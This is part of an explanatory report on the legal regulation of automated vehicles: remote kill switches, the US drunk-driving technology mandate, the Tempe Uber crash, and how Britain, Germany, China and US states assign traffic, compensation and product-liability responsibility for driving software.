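The United States does not apply Regulation 155, but it has a connected-vehicle rule that restricts who may supply automated driving software and the hardware and software that let a car communicate with the outside world. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule on 14 January 2025 because China or Russia might compel companies to share data or allow remote access to cars.

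The restrictions on software, and on sales by manufacturers under Chinese or Russian control, start with model year 2027, so they already affect new cars. Those on imported communications hardware start with model year 2030, or on 1 January 2029 for parts without a model year. The rule exempts cars already on the road and vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more, so it would not cover a bus like the one Ruter tested. According to *BIS Restricts Import and Sales of Automotive Tech*, from the law firm Wiley, manufacturers under Chinese or Russian control are also barred from offering commercial services with automated cars, which could include robotaxis.

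BIS has since relaxed the rule slightly through three general authorizations, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Congress may tighten it. In May 2026, a House committee approved a bill that would ban the sale, manufacture and import of vehicles from countries such as China, with some exemptions, according to ITS America's *Surface Transportation Reauthorization* (2026).

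The American rule and Regulation 155 complement each other because they address different risks. The American rule excludes some companies that a hostile government could pressure, but an American company could still lose control of its fleet through one poorly protected key. Regulation 155 addresses that weakness, but an authority that approves a manufacturer's procedures can't be sure that the manufacturer's government won't later order it to misuse its access to the cars.

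### Lenders, police and former partners

People with authorized access to a remote stop may still use it in ways that others dispute. Some American lenders fit cars with a device that keeps the car from starting when the borrower misses a payment. Lenders argue that the device makes the car cheaper to recover, which lets them lend to people with poor credit. But it may leave a borrower stranded far from home or unable to reach a hospital.

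These devices have also shown why one employee should not control many cars. In 2010, Wired reported that more than 100 drivers in Austin, Texas, found their cars disabled or their horns sounding uncontrollably. Police arrested a former employee of the dealership that sold the cars, who had allegedly used a colleague's account. Requiring a second person's approval, or capping the number of cars one employee could control, would have limited the damage.

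Police can also ask for a remote stop. Since 2009, General Motors' OnStar service has been able to slow some stolen cars at their request, after an officer confirms that the car is in sight and conditions are safe. Robotaxis raise a harder problem, because stopping the car and keeping it there may also detain the passenger. Requiring a court order except in emergencies, and keeping a permanent record of each command, would let passengers challenge misuse without preventing police from stopping a dangerous car.

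A private owner can also misuse remote access. The House bill would require manufacturers to cut off a domestic abuser's access to a survivor's connected car within two business days of a request, ITS America reports.

### Section 24220 and the "kill switch"

Section 24220 of the 2021 Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act, the subject of the loudest American dispute over kill switches, directs NHTSA to require drunk-driving prevention technology in new passenger cars. It does not require a remote stop. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress, quotes the law's definition, under which the technology must passively monitor the driver's performance for signs of impairment, passively detect a blood alcohol level at or above the legal limit, or do both. If it detects either, it must "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation".

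The definition does not provide for a command from police or any other authority. Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* (2026) is therefore right that the law creates no government-controlled switch. But the law would require a system that can prevent the car from being driven, and much of the criticism concerns that power. An opinion piece in CBT News, an outlet for car dealers, objects that the system would act on "assumptions rather than certainty". Hoodline (2026) reports that critics also fear surveillance and cars that will not move in an emergency.

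The fear of false alarms is well founded. NHTSA warns that even 99.9 per cent accuracy could produce "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year. Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year, so one error per 1,000 trips would mean 227 million errors, which is above NHTSA's range. NHTSA cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of drunk driving in 2020. If each episode was one trip, nearly two-thirds of the drivers the system stopped would be sober.

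Supporters point to the deaths the technology could prevent. In 2023, 12,429 people died in crashes involving a driver at or above the legal alcohol limit, about 30 per cent of all US traffic deaths. ArcaMax reports that Frank Pallone, a senior House Democrat, told colleagues the technology under development does not track a car's location or store data that would compromise privacy. The definition NHTSA quotes contains no such guarantee. Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports argues that the sensors should work only inside the car and send nothing to the manufacturer or data brokers. Adding those limits to the rule would answer much of the privacy objection, but it would not help a sober driver when the system wrongly prevents the car from starting.

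It is also unsettled what a car should do if it detects that the driver is impaired once the car is moving. NHTSA says that preventing the car from setting off is likely to be effective, but warns that stopping it in its lane could have "significant unintended consequences". Most cars on sale have no automated driving system that could take them to the shoulder instead.

NHTSA missed the original November 2024 deadline for the rule. The law allows an extension of up to three years, to 15 November 2027, but in its February report the agency gave no date for a rule and said it had found no suitable technology ready for sale. In January 2026, the House voted 268 to 164 against an amendment to cut off the rule's funding. But in June, the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 27 for a spending bill that would block the money, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking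 Drunk Driving ‘Kill Switch’* (2026). Fix (2026) reported in *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* that NHTSA had still not formally proposed a rule by late October. No 2027 model has to include the technology.

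## Whom the law names as responsible for the driving

When a computer drives the car, a legislature can legally treat the developer, the owner, the manufacturer or even the software as the driver. It can also make one party liable for traffic penalties and another for compensating the victim, while leaving criminal law unchanged.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at 45 mph, with an Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, in the driver's seat to intervene if necessary. The NTSB's official report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, shows that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed the system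 not to brake in an emergency and relied on Vasquez to do so. She was looking down towards her phone until about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

A car travelling at 45 mph covers about 113 metres in 5.6 seconds. If it brakes at 7 m/s², which is hard but possible on a dry road, it stops in about 29 metres. A system that had recognized the danger within 4 seconds of detecting Herzberg could therefore have stopped before reaching her. In this car, only Vasquez could make that stop, and the system was not designed to alert her.

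The investigators named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. They also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its test drivers and too little effort to keep them attentive. They listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs as further factors.

Only one of these parties faced criminal charges. In a March 2019 letter, an Arizona county attorney found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that the office did not explain its decision. Wamsley, in *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*, quotes Bryant Walker Smith's warning that the letter did not exonerate Uber and might indicate little about how the law would treat developers in future.

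Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, according to DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020). She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that her lawyer argued Uber shared the blame because it had sent her out without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road.

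Uber paid Herzberg's family a settlement soon after the crash, so no court had to decide in that claim whether the company had been careless. Its employee was later convicted. If the driver's seat had been empty, a car with the same software could have killed Herzberg in the same way, but there would have been no employee with one clear duty for prosecutors to charge.

### Britain: the insurer pays and the developer answers for the driving

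Britain dealt with compensation first, in the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the people it injures. The victim has to show that the car at least partly caused the accident, but not that anyone was careless or that the software had a defect. The person in the driver's seat can claim too, whereas a driver who causes an ordinary crash usually cannot claim for their own injuries under the compulsory part of the policy. If the car belongs to a public body exempt from insurance, that body pays instead.

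The insurer pays less if the victim was partly to blame, as a cyclist riding at night without lights might be. It owes nothing to the person in charge of the car if the accident happened entirely because that person let the car drive itself when it was not appropriate to do so.

After paying, the insurer can claim against anyone else who would have been liable to the victim, such as a manufacturer that supplied defective software. It has two years to bring this claim and must prove the carelessness or defect, which the victim did not have to do.

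Whether it is worth an insurer's while to recover a payout from the manufacturer depends on the amount at stake. In a hypothetical case, an insurer that has paid out £20,000 would have little reason to spend £150,000 on experts to examine the driving software. But cars of the same model run much the same software, so an insurer with 200 similar claims could seek £4 million using largely the same evidence. If insurers don't pursue such claims, owners pay for the manufacturer's mistakes through their premiums.

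#### Owners who skip updates

The 2018 Act lets an insurer's policy exclude an insured person's own injuries if the accident results directly from their failure to install a safety-critical update, meaning one without which the car would be unsafe to use. The person must have known, or should have known, that the update was safety-critical. The same applies to software changes that the policy forbids.

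The insurer still pays a cyclist hit by the car, but it can then recover the money from the insured person, as far as the policy allows. An owner who ignores an update for months could therefore have to pay for the cyclist's lifelong care.

The exception matters only if the car will drive itself without the update. California requires manufacturers to prevent this in privately owned cars, so owners there have less opportunity to make the mistake. A British court might also have to decide whether an owner "ought" to have understood that an update was critical when the car listed it among a dozen others.

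#### The 2024 Act

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 addresses who is responsible for a traffic offence, which an insurer's payout does not settle. Under the Act, a vehicle may legally drive itself only if the government has authorized it, and a company must take responsibility for how each authorized vehicle drives. The Act calls this company the "authorised self-driving entity", and it may be the carmaker or the developer of the driving system. The government's safety principles must aim for authorized vehicles to drive at least as safely as careful and competent human drivers.

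If the car runs a red light while driving itself, the authorized developer answers to the regulator. The regulator can require changes, impose a financial penalty, or suspend or withdraw the authorization.

The Act calls the person in the driver's seat the "user-in-charge". While the system is driving, this person is immune from prosecution for offences that arise from the way the car is driven, such as speeding or dangerous driving. The immunity lasts until the end of the transition period, which is the time the user has to take over after the car signals them to do so. It does not cover duties that the driving system cannot perform, such as insuring the car, keeping it roadworthy and making sure children wear seat belts. The user must also remain fit to drive.

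For vehicles with no user-in-charge, the Act requires a licensed operator to supervise the journey and deal with problems such as breakdowns. In a robotaxi service, the developer would be responsible for a car that stopped in a traffic lane because its software misread a sign. If the car then stood there for an hour because nobody responded to its request for help, the regulator would probably hold the operator responsible. The same company can be both developer and operator.

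The Act's main criminal offences for companies apply to a developer or operator that gives the regulator false safety information or withholds information relevant to safety. The penalties are heavier if a death or serious injury follows, and senior managers can also be guilty. Prosecutors can therefore examine what the company knew and disclosed, without having to find an engineer whose carelessness caused a particular crash.

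These offences might still not have covered Uber's conduct in Tempe. A poor safety decision would not by itself be an offence under these provisions, and a company that openly told the regulator it had disabled emergency braking would have concealed nothing. The regulator could refuse authorization, and after a death the company could be prosecuted under the general law on corporate manslaughter.

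#### The timetable

The insurance rules have been in force since April 2021, but they apply only to cars that the government recognizes as able to drive themselves. In June 2025, the government said it would implement the 2024 Act in full in the second half of 2027. It also brought forward a permit scheme for taxi-like and bus-like services, with the first pilots planned for spring 2026. Owners of private cars cannot rely on the user's immunity until the Act is fully implemented.

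### Germany: the owner is liable without fault

Germany already had a rule that applies even when no human is driving. Under section 7 of its Road Traffic Act, a car's keeper (*Halter*) must pay if the operation of the car kills or injures someone or damages property, even if nobody was careless. The keeper is the person or firm that uses the car for its own purposes and pays its running costs, so a customer with a long lease may be the keeper instead of the leasing company.

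The only general exception is force majeure, an extraordinary outside event such as a natural disaster. A software failure doesn't qualify, because it comes from the car. The owner must carry liability insurance, and the victim can claim directly from the insurer.

Strict liability for deaths and injuries in one accident is normally limited to €5 million, or €10 million if automated driving caused the harm. For property damage, the limits are €1 million and €2 million respectively. A victim who can prove that somebody was at fault may claim more under general civil law.

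The driver is liable as well, unless they can prove that they were not at fault. German law treats a person who switches on a level 3 system as the driver, even while the system is steering. The driver must take over without undue delay when the system signals them to, or when obvious circumstances show that the system can no longer be used as intended. A driver who ignores smoke from the dashboard because no warning has sounded could therefore be at fault.

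Fines and criminal charges depend on the conduct of individual people. A driver who ignores a request to take over might face a charge of causing death or injury by negligence. At level 4, Germany's Road Traffic Act instead divides duties among the owner, the manufacturer and the technical supervisor. Germany does not hold companies criminally liable, but authorities can impose administrative fines on them.

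The car must record its position and the time whenever control passes between the driver and a level 3 system, when the system asks the driver to take over, and when a technical fault occurs. This record can show how long the driver had to respond, but not why the system failed to detect somebody on the road. The victim can be paid without that explanation, but the owner's insurer needs it to recover its money from the manufacturer.

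Making the owner liable spares an injured person from having to investigate the software. The owner also chooses to put the car on the road and can insure the risk in advance. Critics can fairly object that a private owner has no control over the software. Their objection is stronger when the insurer cannot get the technical evidence it needs to recover its payout from another liable party, because owners as a group then bear the cost.

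### China: the manufacturer answers for traffic violations

China's draft revision of its Road Traffic Safety Law would hold the manufacturer responsible for traffic violations. The State Council submitted the draft to the national legislature on 25 August 2026. According to NPC Observer's *NPCSC Session Watch* (2026), it is the first comprehensive revision since the law was enacted in 2003.

The *Road Traffic Safety Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised Draft)*, in Newly Possible's unofficial translation, includes a chapter on automated vehicles. Under Article 95, the ordinary rules apply and the person at the wheel remains responsible if the automated system is off or the car has only driver assistance. The manufacturer or importer must ensure that the system cannot start outside its operating limits.

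Under Article 97, the manufacturer or importer must deal with any violation that occurs while a car's automated driving function is active, and takes the penalty. Newly Possible's *Guide to Provisions Relevant to Automated Driving* explains that a company claiming the violation had nothing to do with the function bears the burden of proof. Placing the burden there makes sense because the manufacturer usually has access to the data that would show what the system did. Zheng Zhifeng, a law professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, supported the change in China Youth Daily's *为自动驾驶划定安全红线* (2026), arguing that it is no longer appropriate to hold the driver responsible when the system is driving.

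Suppose an automated car drives through a red light and the manufacturer says the owner tampered with a camera. Under the draft, the manufacturer would have to prove the tampering and show that it caused the violation. If the evidence was inconclusive, the manufacturer would remain responsible. The phrase "nothing to do with" the function could still be disputed, for example when a worn tyre lengthens the stopping distance and the software fails to allow for it.

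The draft names the vehicle's manufacturer, not the company that writes the driving software or runs a robotaxi service. If these are separate companies, the carmaker might be held responsible for a mistake in software it did not write. Contracts could shift the cost between them. Britain's Act avoids some of this difficulty by having one company accept responsibility before the car goes on the road.

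The penalty may be a weak deterrent. The draft lets traffic police impose on-the-spot fines of up to 500 yuan (roughly $70), which a large manufacturer would hardly notice. It leaves the details of how companies will deal with violations to later rules from the public security ministry. Article 101 would give the authorities much more power, allowing them to order a manufacturer to suspend or stop using a driving system that endangers road safety.

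#### Violations and compensation are separate

Article 97 covers traffic violations and does not make the manufacturer pay every victim, since other parts of the draft cover compensation. Automated cars must have compulsory liability insurance, under rules that the State Council has yet to write. Article 91 sets out who pays for any loss the insurance does not cover.

In a collision between a car and a cyclist who is not at fault, the "motor vehicle party" pays the shortfall. It pays less if the cyclist is partly at fault, and no more than 10 per cent if it is not at fault itself. These rules suit a human driver whose conduct a court can judge. The automated driving chapter does not specify who the motor vehicle party is when the system is driving, or whether a software error counts as that party's fault. A court could treat the owner as the motor vehicle party and the manufacturer as a separate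 defendant under Article 93, which covers defective products.

The chapter has no criminal offence for automated driving either, so prosecutors would have to use China's general criminal law to charge a driver or a company employee after a death.

The draft is not yet law. Public consultation closed on 26 September, according to MLex's *China seeks feedback on road-safety law revision covering autonomous vehicles* (2026). The proposed agenda for the legislature's next session, from 2 to 6 November, did not include a second reading of the revision, according to 法治日报's *决定十四届全国人大常委会第二十五次会议11月2日至6日在京举行* (2026). NPC Observer expects the legislature to pass it after three readings, so the wording on manufacturers could still change.

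### The United States: each state chooses its own driver

American states write most of the rules about driving and compensation, so who legally counts as a car's driver may change when the car crosses a state line.

California's AB 1777, the law on emergency calls and geofences, also covers cases like the Waymo U-turn, where there is no driver to ticket. Since July 2026, it has let police issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. A company that adds the driving system to another firm's car can count as the manufacturer for this purpose, so Waymo would receive the notice for a car built by Jaguar.

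The notice describes the alleged violation but carries no fine. The motor vehicle department can use it when investigating the company. A human who runs a red light in California may pay several hundred dollars, while a robotaxi company may pay nothing unless the department acts. But a restriction on the company's permit is far more serious than a ticket, because it can affect thousands of cars. The notices will therefore matter mainly if the department looks for patterns in them and acts on what it finds.

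Other states have written the driver into their definitions:

| State | Who counts as the driver or operator while the system is on | Purpose of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| California | The person in the driver's seat or, if it is empty, whoever causes the system to engage | Definitions in the state's automated-vehicle law |
| Florida | The automated driving system | Operation of the vehicle under state traffic law |
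| Michigan | The automated driving system, if it can drive without a human operator | Compliance with traffic law |
| Texas, under its 2017 law | The owner of the automated driving system | Compliance with traffic law only |

Florida's definition removes an obstacle to driverless cars by calling the software the driver, so a passenger no longer risks a ticket for failing to keep their hands on the wheel. But software cannot pay a fine or lose a licence. Unless another rule names a company or person behind the software, the definition leaves open who should take the penalty.

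The Texas rule at least makes someone responsible who can pay. It may be easy to apply to a fleet, because the developer often keeps ownership of its driving system. In a privately owned car, the buyer may own the computers while the manufacturer owns the software and licenses it to the buyer. The buyer might then own part of the system that the law treats as the driver, even while asleep in the back seat.

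Neither of these definitions automatically determines who compensates a victim. Michigan goes further for certain ride services that carmakers run, making the carmaker assume liability for crashes in which the driving system is at fault. This resembles the promise a developer makes under the British Act, except that it covers compensation directly.

#### When an American owner has to pay

Most American states have no general rule like Germany's that makes a car's owner liable without fault. An owner may have to pay if they were careless themselves, for example by lending the car to a drunk friend or ignoring a warning that its brakes needed repair. In New York and California, an owner can also be liable for the negligence of someone who drives the car with permission, although California limits the amount. Florida's courts have created a similar rule by treating cars as dangerous objects.

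These rules usually depend on a negligent driver. If the software was driving and the owner wasn't careless, a court has to decide whether a software mistake can count as negligence. A state law that defines the system as the driver for traffic purposes doesn't necessarily settle this. The victim may therefore have to bring a product claim against the manufacturer, which is slower and more expensive than a claim on the owner's insurance.

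Criminal responsibility also depends largely on ordinary state law. California's notice is not a criminal charge, and a prosecutor cannot put software on trial even if the law defines it as the driver. Prosecutors could still charge a company or its staff, as the Arizona prosecutors considered doing after the Tempe crash, if they could prove the necessary conduct and state of mind.

### One crash under four laws

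Suppose a privately owned car with a level 3 system is travelling at 50 km/h on a road open to bicycles. Regulation 157 excludes such roads, so suppose also that this is a later system, approved for them, with the same 10-second handover. The system signals the driver to take over. Four seconds later, while the driver is putting down a tablet and the system is still driving, the car hits a cyclist. The cyclist was riding lawfully, the owner has installed every update, and the injuries cause losses of $140,000, or about 1 million yuan.

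The car covered about 56 metres during those four seconds. Braking at 4 m/s², it could have stopped in about 24 metres. If the system could have detected the cyclist when it issued the request, it had room to stop without the driver's help. The driver still had six seconds left and has a good argument that they did nothing wrong.

**In Britain, with the 2024 Act fully in force,** the car's insurer pays the cyclist. The driver cannot be prosecuted for how the car was driven, because the transition period had not ended. The authorized developer answers to the regulator for any traffic violation. The insurer can seek the $140,000 from the developer or another company if it can prove a defect or carelessness.

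In Germany, the owner is strictly liable and the owner's insurer pays. The driver is presumed to be at fault unless they prove otherwise, and the car's record of its takeover request will help them do so. The driver is unlikely to be fined or prosecuted unless they ignored an obvious danger before the request. After paying, the insurer can pursue the manufacturer, but it bears the loss if that claim fails.

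Under China's draft law, the manufacturer or importer is responsible for any violation because the system was still active. The compulsory insurer pays the cyclist first. Under the present limits for ordinary cars, it would pay at most 200,000 yuan, leaving at least 800,000 yuan for the motor vehicle party to pay. That party is probably the owner, whose commercial insurance may cover the remainder. The owner or insurer might then recover the money from the manufacturer by proving a defect.

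In California, the person in the driver's seat is the operator, so an officer might still write that person an ordinary ticket. A court would have to decide whether someone who was allowed to look away from the road had committed a violation. The driver's liability insurer may settle, but it can also refuse by arguing that its customer was not negligent. The legal minimum coverage is $30,000 for one injured person, which would leave $110,000 unpaid. In the meantime, the cyclist's own health insurer may have to pay the hospital, and the cyclist can sue the manufacturer for the remaining losses.

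| Legal system | Who takes a traffic penalty | Who pays first | Who pays last if a defect is proved | Who pays last if no defect or fault is proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Authorized developer | Car's insurer | Manufacturer or developer | Car's insurer |
| Germany | Driver, if at fault | Owner's insurer | Manufacturer | Owner's insurer |
| China (draft) | Manufacturer or importer | Compulsory insurer | Manufacturer | Compulsory insurer, then probably the owner or a commercial insurer |
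| California | Unsettled, possibly the driver | Often the cyclist's health insurer | Manufacturer | The cyclist and their health insurer |

British and German victims are in a similar position, although the two countries' laws start with different responsible parties. A Californian victim bears much more of the risk that nobody can explain the software's mistake. China's draft is the strictest on the manufacturer for violations, but it gives the cyclist no equally direct claim against the manufacturer for compensation.

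The result would change if the driver did not respond and the crash happened 15 seconds after the request. The British user would have lost the immunity when the transition period ended, and the German driver would struggle to prove that they had taken over without undue delay. The cyclist could still claim from the car's insurer in both countries. In California, the driver's inattention would give the cyclist a stronger negligence claim, and the driver's insurer would have more reason to pay.

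A driver who takes over early to prevent a crash could also face a penalty that they would have avoided by leaving the system in control. Suppose the driver grabs the wheel after three seconds and hits a cyclist one second later, before having time to understand the situation. In Germany, the cyclist can still claim from the owner's insurer without proving fault. In Britain, the insurer may argue that the car was no longer driving itself, which could force the cyclist to prove negligence or show that the system had already caused the accident. The driver would also lose the protection that British law gives while the system is driving. Under China's draft, responsibility for a violation would pass from the manufacturer to the driver.

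## How US product-liability law judges driving software

The injured cyclist in California, with $110,000 of losses, would have to prove that the car or its driving system was defective and that the defect caused the crash. Such claims fall under state law, which varies. Many courts draw on the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), though they are free to depart from it. The Restatement is a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors.

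### Three kinds of defect in identical code

Under the Restatement, a manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a cracked brake disc. The manufacturer is liable even if it took all possible care, and to prove the defect, the victim only has to compare the broken part with the blueprint. Software rarely fits this category, because every car receives the same code, including any faults. Hot Air's *Who's at fault when a driverless car has an accident?* (2014) describes an exception, in which a company accidentally ships some cars with an early version of its software. An update that one car downloaded incorrectly would probably count too.

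Courts have generally treated a fault that every unit shares as a matter of design. A victim could still argue that a bug is a manufacturing defect because it departs from what the engineers intended, even if every car has it. The argument has some force if, for example, the specification required the car to stop for school buses and a typing error made it drive past them. But nobody intends a crash, so this reasoning could make almost any software error a manufacturing defect.

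Most claims about driving software will therefore concern its design. *Self-Driving Vehicles*, a survey by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, gives the example of an algorithm that fails to predict what a pedestrian will do. Hot Air's example is software that doesn't brake harder downhill. If a jury finds such a design defective, every other car with that software has the same defect, so the company has much more at stake in the trial than one victim's compensation.

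A warning defect is a failure to give adequate instructions or to warn of a foreseeable risk, for example by not telling buyers about a system's operating limits. A warning can help the owner of a level 3 car that cannot handle heavy rain, but it does little for a pedestrian, who never sees the manual, or a robotaxi passenger, who couldn't take over. A company usually can't escape liability by warning of a danger that a reasonable design would have removed.

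### Whether software is a product

Strict product liability applies only to products, which the Restatement defines as tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption. Other things, such as electricity, can also be products if people distribute and use them in a similar way. The Restatement does not settle whether software is a product, but its commentary suggests an analogy with sales law, which treats mass-marketed software as a good and software written for one customer as a service.

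Under the prevailing theory, software is not a product, according to an April review of the case law by McWaters and Stubblefield (2026). One reason is free speech, since a publisher should not face strict liability for a mistaken idea in a book. But federal courts applied strict liability to faulty aeronautical charts after planes flew into mountains, because a pilot uses a chart more like a compass than a book.

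The best-known recent ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother sued the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI after her teenage son killed himself. The company argued that its chatbot was software and not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida let the design claim go ahead, treating the app as a product to the extent that the harm came from defects in the app rather than the ideas expressed in it. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) notes that courts had already applied this reasoning to social media platforms. Tech Policy Press' *From Dolls to Downloads* adds ride-hailing apps, which could matter in Austin, where passengers book a Waymo through Uber.

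The court in *Garcia* ruled on the allegations, before any trial. Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court will review the ruling. McGuireWoods, another law firm, still described the wider question as open in March. Berbari and Laws report that in November 2025 a federal court in Illinois, in a case against the betting company DraftKings, wrote that the issue "must be treated thoughtfully".

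Driving software is easier to classify as a product than a chatbot is. It usually comes installed in a car, which is plainly tangible, and it injures people by moving the car, so the free-speech objection hardly applies. Greenberg Traurig finds that courts increasingly treat the driving system as a product, like brakes or airbags.

Strict product liability falls on businesses that sell or otherwise distribute products, which makes it harder to apply to robotaxis. Waymo keeps its cars and sells rides, so it could argue that it distributes no product. The carmaker could argue that it isn't liable because it sold the vehicle without the software that caused the crash. If a court accepted both arguments, an injured pedestrian would have to prove that Waymo was negligent.

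### Two tests for a defective design

Some states use one of two main tests for a design defect, and others use both.

Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in normal or foreseeable use. Jurors can apply this to a car that accelerates through a red light, but they have no everyday experience of how far away a lidar should detect a black tyre on a wet road. In 1994 California's Supreme Court limited the test to cases in which ordinary experience is enough to judge whether the design is safe enough. Advertising may also raise expectations, so a company that promises superhuman driving could find the test harder to pass.

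Under the risk-utility test, jurors weigh the danger of the design against the cost and drawbacks of a safer one. The Restatement requires the victim to identify a reasonable alternative design, and Texas has a similar requirement. In California, once the victim shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The victim could therefore win a case in which neither side can prove much.

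#### A $1,000 sensor

Suppose a car lacks a $1,000 sensor that would prevent one kind of crash, and each such crash causes $10 million of harm. If a car has a 1-in-20,000 chance of that crash during its lifetime, the expected harm is:

$10,000,000 ÷ 20,000 = $500 per car

Suppose a $1,000 sensor would prevent $10 million in harm. If the chance of that harm is 1 in 20,000 per car, the expected harm is $500, half the cost of the sensor, so by this arithmetic the design is not defective without it. If the chance is 1 in 5,000, the expected harm is $2,000 per car, and leaving the sensor out is a defect. The break-even point is 1 in 10,000.

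Other facts can reverse either result:

| Situation | Harm prevented per car | Cost per car | Is the sensor worth its cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-in-20,000 chance | $500 | $1,000 | No |
| Same, but the sensor's price falls to $400 | $500 | $400 | Yes |
| Same chance per mile, in a robotaxi that drives three times as far | $1,500 | $1,000 | Yes |
| 1-in-5,000 chance | $2,000 | $1,000 | Yes |
| Same, but the sensor prevents only 40 per cent of the crashes | $800 | $1,000 | No |

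The same missing sensor could therefore be a defect in a robotaxi but not in a private car.

If the safer design is a software change, its cost per car depends on the size of the fleet. A $5 million project costs $1,250 per car for 4,000 cars and $250 per car for 20,000. The change may also have drawbacks. If the new software brakes more readily for objects it can't identify, it might prevent $500 of pedestrian injuries per car but cause $600 of rear-end collisions per car.

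The most important number is the chance that a car will have such a crash during its life, and it is also the hardest to measure. In a fleet of 4,000 cars, a 1-in-20,000 chance means 0.2 expected crashes over the fleet's life, and a 1-in-5,000 chance means 0.8. Even at the higher risk, the fleet has a 45 per cent chance of never having such a crash. The two sides' experts can't tell from crash records alone which figure is right, so they have to argue from simulations and near misses.

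### Three standards applied to one crash

Suppose a man is crossing a street in daylight, carrying a sheet of plywood that hides most of his body. The driving software misclassifies him as a fixed object, and the car hits him. Any attentive human driver would have braked, but the car's fleet has 80 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers do.

**A safer design.** Tray Gober, an injury lawyer in Austin, says in FreightWaves' *Autonomous trucking faces growing product liability risks* that jurors in a product case will have to decide whether a safer alternative design existed when the company produced the vehicle, rather than compare the vehicle with a human driver. The man might propose software that brakes for any large moving object it can't identify. If his experts show that this was feasible and would not have caused worse crashes elsewhere, he wins despite the fleet's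 good record. Otherwise he loses, even though almost any human driver would have stopped for him.

**The competent human driver.** Koopman and the law professor William Widen propose that the law treat the software as a "computer driver". Under their proposal in *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*, a jury could find negligence whenever the computer driver took less care than an attentive, unimpaired human would have taken in similar circumstances. The man with the plywood would win without proposing a better design. The fleet's record wouldn't count either, just as thirty years of careful driving don't excuse a motorist who runs over a pedestrian through inattention.

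**Fleet-wide statistics.** Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, bases his argument on the fact that one operating system drives the whole fleet. He argues that a manufacturer has met its duty to design the software safely if pre-launch test data show that the fleet is at least twice as safe as conventional vehicles. A fleet with 80 per cent fewer crashes is five times as safe, so if the pre-launch tests showed the same, the man's design claim fails under Geistfeld's standard.

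Geistfeld's rule gives engineers a clear target and avoids penalizing a company for one failure in a system that prevents many crashes. But proving that a system meets the target takes a lot of driving. Even a fleet with no fatal crashes would need about 450 million miles to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its fatal crash rate was less than half the US average. Waymo has driven about 270 million. Injuries are more common, so a company could prove its injury record much sooner, although a major software update might make the older miles less relevant.

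Average risk can also fall while some people face more risk. Suppose driverless cars cut a city's annual road deaths from 100 to 50, while pedestrian deaths rise from 20 to 25. The cars would pass a twice-as-safe test but be more dangerous to pedestrians. Koopman and Widen therefore treat the overall balance of risk as one criterion among several. They also want developers to avoid negligent driving and limit the transfer of risk onto vulnerable people.

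The human-driver standard has a different weakness in that it doesn't account for a driverless car's advantages over a human. Gober describes a crash in Austin in which a human driver hit another vehicle and ricocheted into a driverless car. If no human could have avoided the collision, the company has met the human-driver standard. Under the design standard, a jury could still consider whether a car with sensors facing in every direction should have braked or swerved.

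| Standard | Man carrying plywood | Ricochet in Austin |
|---|---|---|
| Safer design | Depends on the experts | Depends on the experts |
| Competent human driver | Victim wins | Company probably wins |
| Fleet-wide statistics | Company wins | Company wins |

The human-driver standard is the most practical for everyday crashes because jurors already know what careful driving looks like. A plaintiff still needs a design claim when only a machine could have avoided the crash. Fleet statistics are more useful to a regulator deciding whether to allow the cars on the road than to a court deciding whether to compensate one person.

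### The cost of proving a design defect

An expert may be able to point to the faulty line in a conventional program. Webb (2017) lists the belief that self-driving cars run on classical algorithms as a common misconception. Much of a modern driving system consists of models that engineers train on large numbers of examples. Their behaviour depends on millions of numerical values, and no single value contains the mistake about the plywood.

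To prove a design defect in such a model, the victim's experts may have to:

1. obtain the exact software version, the sensor records and the training data, usually under a secrecy order
2. replay the records to reproduce the mistake
3. propose a better design, such as a model trained on more images of people carrying large objects
4. show that it would have braked in this crash
5. show that it would not drive worse elsewhere

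The last step is especially hard because retraining a model can change its behavior in unrelated situations. The manufacturer probably has the only simulator that can test for this properly.

If the experts work for 600 hours at $500 an hour, they cost $300,000. A lawyer who takes a third of the compensation would earn only $20,000 from a $60,000 claim for a broken arm, so has no reason to accept the case. The same experts would cost 3 per cent of a $10 million claim. Design claims are therefore realistic mainly for people with catastrophic injuries, or for large groups who can share the expense.

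A negligent-driving claim avoids most of this work, because jurors can watch the video and learn how far away the man was when he became visible. This is the main practical argument in Koopman (2023), *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts*, which proposes keeping product liability in its usual role without making it the only remedy for everyday crashes.

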